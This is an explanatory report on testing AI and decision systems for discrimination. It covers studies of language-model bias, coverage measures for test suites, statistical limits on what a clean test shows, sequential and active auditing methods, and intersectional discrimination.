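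Other medical tasks have produced larger effects. Young and Matthews cite their own earlier test of emergency triage, in which changing the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. These rates include ordinary variation between answers and do not show which gender fared worse. Another triage study they review used patients' real outcomes as a reference. It found harmful changes in priority for homeless patients and patients with a psychiatric history, but not for patients of any particular race.

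There is less evidence on lending. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial difference in decisions about 12 invented credit files, but their lending rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one reported for charitable aid. Tamkin and colleagues' housing questions include a rental application and a place in public housing. The questions are paragraphs about invented people, and Claude 2.0 answered them in 2023. Its answers are weak evidence of how a landlord's screening software treats tenants today.

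### Tests of models and tests of products

In nearly all these studies, researchers wrote a prompt and sent it to a general-purpose model. A product that employers buy has its own hidden instructions, and may combine the model's answer with other scores, apply a cutoff, or show a recruiter only the first page of results. Any of these can create a gap between groups or remove one found in the model's answers.

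Very few outsiders have tested commercial CV-screening tools. Wilson and Caliskan wrote in 2024 that there had been no external audit of these tools for racial or gender bias, mainly because vendors keep them closed. They knew of one audit done with a vendor's cooperation, which found no adverse impact but relied on assumptions that make the result hard to generalise. Vendors' own statements are a poor substitute for audits. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites 2020 research that found vendors' claims about reducing bias often don't match any technically defensible definition of fairness.

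Regulation and lawsuits have produced little more evidence. Gaebler and colleagues report that employers published only 19 audits linked to New York City's audit requirement in its first six months. The ratios it requires compare groups of real candidates and involve no paired tests. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest American companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling does not decide whether the software discriminates. Gao and colleagues call the case the first of its kind to target algorithmic hiring broadly.

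The best-documented test of a widely used product is OpenAI's study of whether ChatGPT's replies depend on the user's name, which the product can store. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) describes the method. The study used real conversations, and a second language model compared the replies so that people did not have to read private chats. Human raters checked that model's judgements separately. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, the study covered 66 tasks, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, mainly in English. It tested how ChatGPT treats its users, so equal treatment there would not show that ChatGPT treats job candidates equally when a recruiter asks it to compare their CVs.

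## How is the coverage of a test suite measured?

Coverage measures how much of the input space, or of the system's behaviour, a test suite has exercised. Testers use it to find what they have not yet tried and to decide when to stop. In ordinary software, they usually measure it on the code. *Statement coverage* is the share of lines that ran in at least one test. *Branch coverage* is the share of the program's branches, such as the "yes" and "no" sides of each condition, that at least one test took.

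Suppose a hand-written loan program approves anyone who earns at least $50,000, approves lower earners with at least $20,000 in savings, and denies everyone else. Three applicants are enough to run every line: one who earns $80,000, one who earns $30,000 and has $25,000 saved, and one who earns $30,000 and has no savings. If the program also had a line that denied people from one postcode, these tests would probably not trigger it, but a coverage report would show that it never ran.

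A program can pass a test suite with full coverage and still contain errors. If the programmer typed "more than $50,000" instead of "at least $50,000", the same three tests would run every line and pass, because none of the applicants earns exactly $50,000. Coverage also can't reveal a rule the programmer forgot to write.

A neural network has no obvious counterpart to lines and branches. It applies the same multiplications and additions to every applicant, so a single test can run nearly all of its code. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, that conventional software has explicit control logic, whereas a neural network's decision-making is implicit in the numbers it has learned. Black-box testers cannot see the code anyway, so they have to measure coverage on the inputs.

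### Counting values and combinations

The simplest black-box measure is the share of attribute values that appear in at least one test. If a form has ten attributes with five values each, five tests can cover all 50 values, because each test uses one value of every attribute. Those five tests might include a self-employed applicant and an applicant who rents, but no self-employed applicant who rents.

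*t-way coverage* is the share of value combinations of any *t* attributes that appear in at least one test. For example, a suite with complete 2-way coverage contains every pair of values from two different attributes. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) counts only valid combinations, so leaving out invalid ones, such as a five-year-old with a mortgage, doesn't lower a suite's coverage. The tester also has to divide continuous attributes such as income into bands so that the number of combinations is finite.

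Covering every pair takes surprisingly few tests. With three yes-or-no attributes, there are eight possible inputs, but four are enough:

| Test | Owns a home | Has a job | Has debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. The saving is much greater on a longer form. Ten attributes with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible inputs, but far fewer small combinations:

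| Combination | Ways to choose the attributes | Value combinations for each choice | Total to cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 45 | 25 | 1,125 | at least 25 |
| Triples | 120 | 125 | 15,000 | at least 125 |
| Fours | 210 | 625 | 131,250 | at least 625 |

The last column follows from the third. Any two attributes have 25 pairs of values, and each test contains only one of those pairs, so a suite needs at least 25 tests to include them all. The true minimum for ten attributes is higher, because 25 tests can cover every pair only if no pair is repeated, and that is impossible with more than six attributes of five values each. The same six-attribute limit applies to covering triples with 125 tests. Even so, 250 tests are enough to cover every triple in a space of nearly ten million inputs.

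### What a complete suite can miss

Testers who use t-way suites assume that a fault depends on only a few attributes. If it depends on at most t, a suite with complete coverage is guaranteed to include the combination that triggers it. Suppose the ten attributes on the form are all unprotected, and the tester runs every test once for each race. Suppose also that the program treats Black applicants worse whenever they rent, are self-employed and want a car loan, whatever else they enter. A complete 3-way suite must contain at least one applicant with those three values, so comparing that applicant's results across races will expose the bias. A suite of 250 random applicants would miss it about 13% of the time.

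Now suppose that the program discriminates only if the applicant has also been a customer for less than a year. The bias depends on four unprotected attributes, which have 5⁴ = 625 combinations of values. A suite of 250 tests can contain at most 250 of these, so it leaves out at least 375, and the combination that triggers the bias may be among them. The tester could then truthfully report complete 3-way coverage and no split pairs, even though 15,625 of the possible profiles would get a different answer for a different race. (Race does not count as one of the four attributes, because the tester tries every race anyway.)

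Learned models often combine all the attributes at once, which makes it riskier to rely on covering only pairs or triples of attribute values. For example, a model might add up points for ten attributes, subtract two points if the applicant is Black, and approve everyone above a cutoff. Race would then change the decision only for applicants whose total is close to the cutoff, and that total depends on all ten attributes. A test suite that covers every pair or triple may include such an applicant by luck, especially if many applicants are close to the cutoff, but it isn't guaranteed to.

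Coverage also depends on the width of the bands. Wider bands take fewer tests to reach 100% coverage, but those tests can miss discrimination within a band. Suppose a lender's program has an income threshold of $45,000 for white applicants and $50,000 for Black applicants. If the tester uses a band from $40,000 to $60,000, a test at $55,000 covers the band but misses the discrimination, because $55,000 is above both thresholds.

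### t-way suites in fairness testing

In *A Combinatorial Approach to Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models*, Patel, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2022) built 2-way test suites for three datasets. They also suggested that a few factors may cause an individual fairness violation, even if many affect the model as a whole.

1. They list every value of each categorical attribute in the training data and divide most numerical attributes into at most eight bands. An algorithm chooses the bands so that most people in the same band have the same outcome.
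2. Another algorithm finds rules that link attributes in the data. They use the top ten rules as constraints, to exclude unrealistic combinations.
3. A tool called ACTS generates tests that cover the remaining pairs, and each band is then swapped for a random number within it.
4. They change one or more protected attributes in each test and check whether the model's output changes.

The paper illustrates this with a university admissions model that uses three genders, four races, ten states and eight bands of exam scores. These make 960 combinations, and the suite has 80 tests. In one test, the model admits a white man from California with a score of 92 but rejects a Black woman from California with the same score.

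Patel and colleagues then tested four kinds of model on each dataset. The COMPAS data describe criminal defendants, and the models predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The last four columns give the number of tests that revealed discrimination.

| Dataset | Tests | Logistic regression | Random forest | SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | 676 | 58 | 25 | 23 | 11 |
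| German credit | 81 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 26 |
| COMPAS | 64 | 27 | 37 | 24 | 4 |

The suites found discrimination in all 12 models. Different models failed on different tests. No single test found discrimination in all four census models or in all four German credit models, and only four tests found it in all the COMPAS models. A test that finds no discrimination in one model is therefore worth keeping, because it may still find it in another. The failure rates, which range from 1.6% to 58%, are not estimates of the causal discrimination score, because ACTS did not choose the tests at random.

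Patel and colleagues didn't run random suites of the same size for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much covering pairs helped. Their constraints may also hide some discrimination. A rule that describes most people in the training data can exclude unusual but real applicants, and a model may treat such applicants less predictably.

Perez Morales, Kitamura and Takada (2021), in *Coverage-Guided Fairness Testing*, did compare a t-way suite with random sampling. They were concerned that random testing found different discrimination on each run and so missed some every time. They replaced the random first stage of the search tool Aequitas with a t-way suite. On six models trained on two datasets, their version found more discriminatory inputs than earlier work. This is better evidence for t-way suites, although near-duplicates may account for part of the higher count.

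Like fairCheck, the proof-of-concept tool VBT-CT describes a model with logical constraints and solves them to find likely discriminatory inputs. It then uses t-way sampling to pick a varied set of solutions.

### Trees, grammars and latent spaces

A tester can also measure something like branch coverage with a surrogate decision tree of the kind some search methods use. Path coverage is the share of the tree's paths that at least one test follows. If the tree has 20 paths and the suite follows 15, coverage is 75%, and the tester can use the other five paths to choose which applicants to try next.

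These paths belong to the tree, not the system, so a suite can cover all of them and still miss a rule that the tree failed to learn. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020), which uses such trees to test models for a different requirement, monotonicity, acknowledges that its method depends crucially on how well the trees approximate the model. A tree is especially likely to miss a rare form of discrimination, because few of its training queries will have triggered that discrimination.

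For text, a tester who generates sentences from a grammar can count how many of the grammar's rules and words the suite uses. For example, a grammar might build sentences such as "The cleaner feels enraged" from ten occupations and eight emotions. Ten sentences can use every word, but covering every pair of occupation and emotion takes 80. The larger suite is worth the effort if a sentiment program misjudges only sentences about enraged cleaners, which the smaller suite may not include. Neither measure accounts for sentences the grammar cannot produce, which include most of what people write.

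Photographs have neither a list of attributes nor a grammar, so one solution is to use the latent space of a generative model, which represents each picture as a short list of numbers. *Input Distribution Coverage* (IDC) divides the range of each number into intervals and measures t-way coverage of the resulting cells. With ten numbers and five intervals each, there are 1,125 pairs to cover, as on the loan form. A related measure, KMCC, also counts cells of a latent space. According to Dola's *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, IDC reflects the combinations of features in a test set and is more sensitive to their variety than the measures it was compared with.

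The same cells can guide test generation. *CIT4DNN*, by Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, presents a tool that picks combinations of intervals, turns them into inputs, and can concentrate on rare ones. *Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models using Combinatorial Testing* uses this approach to test a black-box model for discrimination, generating t-way tests in a latent space and testing the model on the reconstructed records.

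Latent coverage depends on the data that trained the generative model. If that data included few older women with dark skin, pictures of them may occupy a tiny part of the latent space, and a suite could cover nearly every cell with hardly any such pictures. The latent coordinates are also unlabelled, so a tester who finds an empty cell may have to generate a picture from it to see what is missing.

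### Measures that need the model's internals

Most research on coverage for neural networks uses information that a black-box tester doesn't have. A network is made of small units called neurons, each of which produces a number, its *activation*, for every input. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. *Neuron boundary coverage* is based on how many neurons have activations above or below the range that the training data produced.

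*Surprise adequacy* measures how much a network's activations for a test input differ from those for its training data. The idea is that more surprising inputs are more likely to reveal errors. A tester needs both the network's internals and its training data to calculate this measure.

None of these measures is specific to discrimination, but *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduced some that are. ("Adequacy" is the usual term for whether a suite has tested enough.) Its tool, DeepFAIT, uses a generative model to change the apparent race of a face, then runs the original and altered pictures through the network under test and compares each neuron's activations. DeepFAIT classifies a neuron as fairness-related if the difference between its two activations tends to be larger or smaller in pairs that receive different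 predictions than in pairs that receive the same one.

The tool then calculates five measures using only these neurons. One is the Tanimoto coefficient, the number of neurons that are active for both pictures divided by the number that are active for at least one. If 40 neurons are active for the original face, 50 for the altered face and 30 for both, the coefficient is 30 / (40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. A low value means the network processes the two faces differently, even if it gives them the same label.

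Zhang and colleagues report that their measures correlate strongly with fairness on two collections of faces and can guide a search for unfair pairs. Some correlation is expected, because the researchers chose neurons that behave differently in unfair pairs. A stricter test would check whether the measures also predict kinds of discrimination that were not used to choose the neurons.

Adequacy measures for fairness tests, such as DeepFAIT's, were rare. *Software Fairness: An Analysis and Survey* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 papers and found "little or very few works" on them.

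### Does higher coverage find more discrimination?

Later researchers have mostly tested whether general measures, such as neuron coverage, help to find discrimination. They may well help, because an adequacy measure can rise a little with each new input, while a paired test returns only "same" or "different" and so gives a search no sign of progress until it finds discrimination. In preliminary tests reported in *Contexts Matter*, Du and Chen (2024) found that searches guided by adequacy measures uncovered up to about 20% more discrimination than searches guided directly by paired tests.

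Du and Chen's main experiments, which ran three search tools on 12 datasets with five adequacy measures and recorded the share of generated inputs that were discriminatory, were less encouraging. Neuron coverage and two versions of surprise adequacy were generally helpful. With neuron boundary coverage and a closely related measure, the search tended to find less discrimination as adequacy improved. However, Du and Chen count lower values of these two measures as better, while other researchers usually count higher values as better, so this choice may partly explain the result.

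The usefulness of the measures also varied with how the model was trained. Of 53 earlier papers that Du and Chen reviewed, 41 assumed ideal conditions, with well-tuned training settings and unbiased data. Du and Chen compared models trained under these conditions with models trained under worse ones. When they varied the training settings, most adequacy measures were only weakly related to the discrimination found.

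| Change from ideal conditions | Comparisons in which the tools found discrimination more effectively |
|---|---|
| Poorly tuned training settings | 15 of 36 |
| Unbalanced groups in the data | 22 of 36 |
| Biased labels in the data | 23 of 36 |

Du and Chen attribute these differences to how easily a search can improve its adequacy score under each condition. A simpler explanation may account for part of the difference in the last two rows. Models trained on biased data probably discriminate more, so there is more for the tools to find.

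Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) reached a more negative conclusion in *An Empirical Study on Correlations Between Deep Neural Network Fairness and Neuron Coverage Criteria*. They compared seven coverage measures with six fairness measures on nine datasets and found only a limited correlation. The correlation was even weaker in models that had been adjusted to reduce bias, where the remaining discrimination is likely to be hardest to find. Some of the coverage and fairness measures also changed as the suite grew, and two measures that both depend on the number of tests can appear related when neither predicts the other.

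Coverage is also a doubtful guide to other faults in neural networks. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, questioned the common assumption that raising neuron coverage improves a test suite, and Du and Chen cite their results as evidence that it may not. *Neuron importance-aware coverage analysis for deep neural network testing* likewise notes that measures based on a network's internal elements have limited correlation with finding defects. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) found that some of these measures do track how comprehensive a test set is, but are not robust.

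*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why coverage can rise without revealing more errors. The researchers tested seven coverage measures on language models including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made small changes to them. Some changes were harmless, such as misspelling "How" as "Htow" in one question. Others, such as changing "medicine" to "medicwne", made the model give a wrong answer.

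Adding the harmless variants to the original texts raised neuron boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points in one family of models, and adding the error-causing variants instead raised it by 22.1 points. Across all the measures and models, the error-causing texts added only about 0.3 points more than the harmless ones, so coverage rose mainly because the texts were new.

The choice of threshold can also make neuron coverage uninformative. At a threshold of 0.25, the original texts already covered 100% of BERT's neurons, so no further test could raise coverage. At 0.75, they covered 83%.

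Ren and colleagues found more errors when they used coverage to guide test generation. Of 10,000 texts produced by random changes, 1,589 caused a wrong classification. Keeping the changes that raised neuron coverage increased this only to 1,604, but using three coverage measures together increased it to 2,045. The researchers call the improvement slight, but it is 29% more errors than random changes produced, for less than five minutes of extra computing. On translation and summarising tasks, the three measures took more than two hours. The figures may not apply to fairness tests of current models, because the errors were ordinary mistakes rather than discrimination and the newest model tested dates from 2023.

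The measures were better at detecting a repetitive suite. Ren and colleagues compared varied texts with sets made from slight variants of a few texts, and coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 classification comparisons. It also ranked suites correctly by the balance of their categories in 30 of 33. A black-box tester can make a similar check with t-way coverage. If a search reports 10,000 discriminatory inputs but they contain only a small share of the possible pairs of values, many are probably near-copies.

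## How many tests are enough, and what does finding nothing show?

Testers can't run every possible input through most decision systems. Du and Chen give the number of possible inputs for eight datasets that fairness researchers often use. The smallest, a law-school dataset, has 9.2 million, the US census data have 4.81 billion, and the largest, KDD, has 4.13 quadrillion. At 1,000 queries a second, running them all would take about two and a half hours for the law-school data, eight weeks for the census data and 131,000 years for KDD.

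A few hundred or a few thousand random tests are enough to estimate what share of inputs are discriminatory, but not to show that none are.

### Estimating a rate

Suppose a share *p* of all inputs are discriminatory. A test on a random input then finds discrimination with probability *p*. If a tester runs *r* such tests, the share that find discrimination will vary around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*r*). For large *r* the variation is close to a normal distribution, so the margin of error is

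margin = *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*r*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.576 for 99%. Themis, the tool by Galhotra and colleagues, uses this formula.

The margin of error does not depend on the size of the input space. If 120 of 1,000 random inputs are discriminatory, the estimate is 12%, give or take two percentage points at 95% confidence, whether the space contains 9.2 million inputs or 4.13 quadrillion. For the same reason, a national opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as informative in a large country as in a small one.

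To find the number of tests needed for a given margin, solve the formula for *r*. The tester doesn't know *p* in advance, but *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 0.25, its value when *p* is one half. For 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05, the settings in one of Galhotra and colleagues' experiments, the worst case is

*r* = 2.576² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 664.

A margin of one percentage point would take about 16,600 tests, because a margin five times smaller takes 25 times as many.

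Measuring the causal discrimination score takes at least two runs of the program for each of these tests. For the group discrimination score, the margin applies to each group's approval rate, so if two rates each have a margin of five points, the gap between them has a margin of about seven.

### Where the formula fails

Themis usually stops before 664 tests. Once it has run a minimum number, it recalculates the margin after every test, using the share found so far as *p*, and stops when the margin is small enough. If the share stays near 10%, about 240 tests are enough.

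This stopping rule fails when Themis has found no discriminatory inputs. The estimate of *p* is then zero, so the margin is also zero, and Themis stops at the minimum number of tests however precise an answer the user wanted. Suppose the minimum is 100 tests and the user asks for a margin of one point with 99% confidence. If 2% of inputs are discriminatory, there is a 13% chance that the first 100 tests will find none and Themis will report a score of zero, which is two points too low.

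Checking after every test causes a related problem. The formula assumes that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance, but Themis is more likely to stop when the estimate is too low by chance, because a low estimate also shrinks the calculated margin. With the same minimum and a margin of five points, Themis will stop after 100 tests if it has found three or fewer discriminatory inputs. If the true share is 8%, this happens 3.7% of the time, and the reported score is then at least five points too low. At the stated confidence of 99%, errors this large should happen no more than 1% of the time.

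Galhotra and colleagues report several causal scores as less than 0.01%. To support a figure that low with 99% confidence, they would need about 46,000 random tests with no discriminatory inputs. With a margin of error of 0.05, Themis could stop testing long before that.

Running a fixed number of tests solves the second problem, and an *exact interval* solves the first. The interval includes every value of *p* that could plausibly have produced the observed count, without relying on the normal distribution. If one of 1,000 inputs is discriminatory, the usual formula gives 0.1% plus or minus 0.2 points, which includes impossible negative rates. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.003% to 0.56%.

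### What a clean result rules out

If a share *q* of inputs are discriminatory, a random test misses them with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent tests all miss them with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With 300 tests, a tester has a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of inputs. To have the same chance of finding one that affects one input in a million, the tester needs about 3 million tests, which take five weeks at one test per second.

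The formula also gives an upper limit on *q* when the tests find nothing. Setting (1 − *q*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *q* of almost exactly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If 1,000 random tests find no discriminatory inputs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.3% of inputs are discriminatory. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/*n*, or 0.46%.

A small share of a large space can still be an enormous number of inputs:

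| Random tests, all clean | Upper limit on the share (95% confidence) | Discriminatory inputs still possible, law-school data | Discriminatory inputs still possible, KDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 272,000 | 122 trillion |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 27,500 | 12 trillion |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 2,760 | 1.2 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | 28 | 12 billion |

These limits assume that one comparison is enough to tell whether an input is discriminatory. When a language model's answers to the same input vary, the tester needs repeated runs to establish this for even one applicant.

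### Stopping early without losing the guarantee

Testers who look at results as they arrive can still use the rule of three if they decide in advance to stop at the first discriminatory input or after 1,000 clean tests. They can't use it if they keep testing until the results look good enough, because each extra look is another chance to be misled.

One remedy is to set the number of looks in advance and divide the permitted error among them. With ten planned looks and a total error of 5%, each look gets 0.5%, and the limit after *n* clean tests is about 5.3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.53%, compared with 0.30% for a single look.

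Other methods allow any number of looks. VeriFair is a tool for checking group fairness that Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018) present in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*. It uses a margin that holds whenever the tester stops:

margin = √{[0.6 ln(log₁.₁ *n* + 1) + (5/9) ln(24/*δ*)] / *n*},

where *δ* is the permitted chance of error. For 1,000 tests and a *δ* of 5%, this comes to 7.8 percentage points, whereas the ordinary formula gives at most 3.1.

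This is reasonable when comparing approval rates of 40% and 60%, but not when looking for rare discriminatory inputs. The margin doesn't shrink when the observed share of such inputs is close to zero, so 1,000 tests that found none would only limit the share to 7.8%. Lowering that limit to 0.3% would take about 710,000 tests.

A modest increase in samples, on the other hand, can greatly reduce the chance of error. Bastani and colleagues tested a neural network that recognises sketches of dogs, to see whether it recognised sketches from outside the United States at least 85% as often as American ones. VeriFair needed 14,000 samples to answer with a one-in-100,000 chance of error, and only twice as many for one in 10 billion.

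Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) take a different approach in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the system favours one group. In each round, the tester obtains one decision for a member of each group, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + *λ*(*Y*₀ − *Y*₁).

*Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are the two decisions. The method sets the stake *λ* from earlier rounds, before seeing the new decisions, and makes it positive or negative depending on which group seems to be approved more often. With a stake of 0.5, the money grows by half if the system approves only the first person, falls by half if it approves only the second, and stays the same if the decisions match.

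If the two groups have equal approval rates, the gambler can't expect to gain, whatever the stakes. A theorem called Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the money ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every round and declare the system unfair when the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole test.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with an ordinary permutation test repeated after each new batch of data. Without a correction for the repetition, the permutation test sometimes detected real unfairness sooner, but only when its false-alarm rate was around half or more. With a correction, it was usually slower than the betting test.

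The betting method tests whether average approval rates are equal, so opposite kinds of unequal treatment can cancel out, as they do in the group discrimination score. It also can't certify that a system is fair. If the rates are equal, the money will probably never reach $20, and the test continues until the tester stops.

Before calling a system fair, a tester usually has to specify how large a gap is acceptable. If the true gap is close to that limit, reaching a verdict takes a very long time. The sketch classifier recognised foreign dogs about 59% as often as American ones. VeriFair took 84 hours when Bastani and colleagues set the required ratio at 60%, and had not finished after 96 hours when they set it at 59%.

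*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* by Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) shows the same effect with a limit of 4,000 queries. The researchers allowed a gap of five percentage points between men and women in predictions of high income. For two models with gaps of about 17 points, their method reached the correct verdict after an average of about 200 queries. For two models with gaps of about 9 points, it used an average of about 2,400 queries, and 25% to 30% of runs ended without a verdict.

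Pitsiorlas and colleagues also compared men and women who actually had high incomes. On the census data, the gaps were 7.5 and 8.2 points, and 70% to 80% of the runs were inconclusive. A test with a fixed sample was always right in these cases, but the comparison is unfair to the sequential method because the fixed sample contained all 3,362 people in the pool. The researchers do not claim exact error rates for their stopping rule. It never cleared a model that broke the limit, but it wrongly rejected one acceptable model in two of 20 runs.

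### Which inputs the limit covers

These limits apply only to the distribution the tester sampled from. Suppose a program discriminates only against self-employed people who live with their parents, who make up 0.1% of possible inputs but 5% of a bank's customers. A test of 1,000 inputs drawn evenly from the whole space will miss the problem 37% of the time, and the tester will then report that less than 0.3% of inputs are discriminatory. That is true of the whole space, but one customer in 20 would get a different answer if their race changed. A random sample of 100 real applications would miss the problem less than 1% of the time.

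A tester can convert a limit for one distribution into a limit for another if they know how much the two distributions differ. In this example, no type of applicant is more than 50 times as common among the customers as among the test inputs, so the limit for customers is 50 × 0.3% = 15%. If the tests leave out some type of customer, they give no limit for those customers.

Chugg and colleagues build a similar correction into their betting method. A type of applicant that is twice as common in the population as in the tests gets double weight. The correction can require many more tests, because the number their theory guarantees to be enough grows roughly with the square of the largest weight.

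All of this depends on an accurate operational profile (the distribution of inputs the system receives in use). Themis gives no confidence level when it calculates scores from a profile or an existing test suite. Galhotra and colleagues explain that such a score is only as reliable as the developers' belief that the inputs are representative.

A guided search that finds nothing does not give an upper limit on the rate of discrimination. If a tool runs 100,000 variants of one applicant without finding discrimination, the tester learns about those 100,000 inputs but cannot apply the rule of three, because the tool did not choose them at random. The search may also have missed discrimination because its assumptions about where to look were wrong. Testers who want both examples of discrimination and a limit on its rate can set aside part of their budget for random tests and calculate the limit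 from those alone.

### Is a model fair if Aequitas finds nothing?

Udeshi and colleagues write that if their search tool, Aequitas, finds no discriminatory input, the model is "fair with high probability". Its local search can start only from a discriminatory input found by its random tests. If those tests find none, the local search never runs, so the rule of three applies to the result as it would to any set of random tests.

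The chance that random sampling finds a discriminatory input depends on how common such inputs are. The researchers argue that it will very probably find one "if such an input exists", but the graph they use to illustrate this assumes that 1% of inputs are discriminatory. At that rate, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one of a million possible inputs is discriminatory, 1,000 random tests have a 0.1% chance of finding it.

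The claim would fail for one of their own models. After retraining, their decision tree still discriminated on an estimated 0.027% of inputs, so 300 random tests would have a 92% chance of finding no discrimination.

More tests can strengthen the evidence for the claim but don't prove it. To estimate the share of discriminatory inputs, Udeshi and colleagues suggest averaging many samples, for example 400 samples of 1,000 inputs. If none of those 400,000 tests found discrimination, the share would be below about 0.00075% with 95% confidence. That would still allow about 36,000 discriminatory inputs in the census input space, based on Du and Chen's count of its size.

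Concluding that a model is "fair with high probability" also requires an assumption about how common fair models are. Suppose half of all models are perfectly fair and the other half discriminate on 1% of inputs. After 300 clean tests, the probability that a model is fair rises from 50% to 95%. If the unfair half discriminate on only 0.01% of inputs, the same result raises the probability to just 51%. A clean run shows only that discriminatory inputs are probably rare among the kind of inputs tested.

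### Choosing queries to save tests

A tester who knows something about how the system works may need far fewer queries than random sampling. Suppose a regulator knows that a lender approves everyone above some income between zero and $128,000, but doesn't know the threshold. The regulator first asks about an applicant who earns $64,000. If the lender approves, the threshold is at most $64,000, and the regulator next asks about $32,000. Seven queries narrow the threshold to a range of $1,000.

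If the regulator also knows how incomes are distributed in each racial group, it can calculate the approval rates without further queries. As long as no more than 1% of either group earns within that $1,000 range, it will know the gap between the groups' approval rates to within one percentage point. Random sampling could take about 19,200 queries per group to reach that precision with 95% confidence.

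Yan and Zhang (2022) develop this idea in *Active Fairness Auditing*. Their auditor knows the distribution of applicants and the general type of model, such as a linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cutoff. The auditor keeps track of every model of that type that fits the answers so far. It chooses each query to narrow the range of possible gaps between groups, and stops when all the remaining models have nearly the same gap, even if it hasn't identified the exact model.

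Random sampling takes a number of queries proportional to 1/*ε*² to estimate the gap between groups to within *ε*. For linear models with *d* features, when each group's features follow a normal distribution, Yan and Zhang prove that the best possible method needs *d* or 1/*ε*² queries, whichever is smaller, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 20 features and a precision of one percentage point, *d* is 20 and 1/*ε*² is 10,000.

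The savings can disappear if the type of model is so flexible that the answers for some applicants reveal little about the rest. Yan and Zhang show that random sampling is then close to the best available method in the worst case. The method that needs the fewest queries in the worst case is impractical to compute, so they offer one that is much faster but may need more queries. If the regulator is wrong about the type of model, the guarantee no longer holds. In the income example, seven queries would not reveal that the lender also refuses everyone from one postcode.

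Choosing queries carefully can also protect against a company that changes its model after the audit. Suppose a group contains 20,000 equally common kinds of applicant and the auditor tests a random 10,000 of them. The estimate will be accurate for the current model, but if the type of model is flexible enough, the company could keep the same answers for those 10,000 and change its decisions for the rest, moving the gap by up to 50 percentage points. Yan and Zhang call an audit *manipulation-proof* if every model of the known type that gives the same answers must have nearly the same gap. A manipulation-proof audit can take many more queries than estimating the current gap.

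An audit that reveals this much about the model may also expose the company's secrets. Ajarra and Basu (2026) raise this objection in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*. In their method, the auditor submits one person from each group and learns only the differences between the decisions. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the difference is 1, 0 or −1, and a 0 does not reveal whether the system approved both people or refused both.

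Ajarra and Basu prove limits on the number of queries for any number of groups. Their upper limit grows as 1/*ε* rather than 1/*ε*², but it also depends on how complicated the differences between groups can be, so it may still be high for flexible models. The method protects the company only if the company, or someone it trusts, calculates the differences before the auditor sees them. That gives the company a chance to falsify them. Ajarra and Basu propose a version that tolerates some false answers, as long as each answer is more likely to be true than false.

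## Can testing reach every combination of groups?

A system can approve men and women at the same rate, and Black and white people at the same rate, while treating one combination much worse. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a simple example. In a population split evenly by race and sex, a program approves only Black men and white women:

| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
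|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The group discrimination score is 0% for race alone and 0% for sex alone, but 100% for the two together. Discrimination that depends on a combination of characteristics is called *intersectional discrimination*.

Milder versions of this problem occur in real systems. When An and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score CVs, the overall racial gap was close to zero, even though the model favoured Black women and penalised Black men. *FairVis* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The software was right about light-skinned men nearly 100% of the time, but about dark-skinned women as little as 65% of the time.

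A paired test on race would reveal the discrimination by the program in the table, because changing anyone's race reverses the decision. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input and passes the paired test for each attribute on every possible input, it cannot discriminate against any combination of groups. A tester could turn any combination into any other by changing one attribute at a time, and no step would change the answer.

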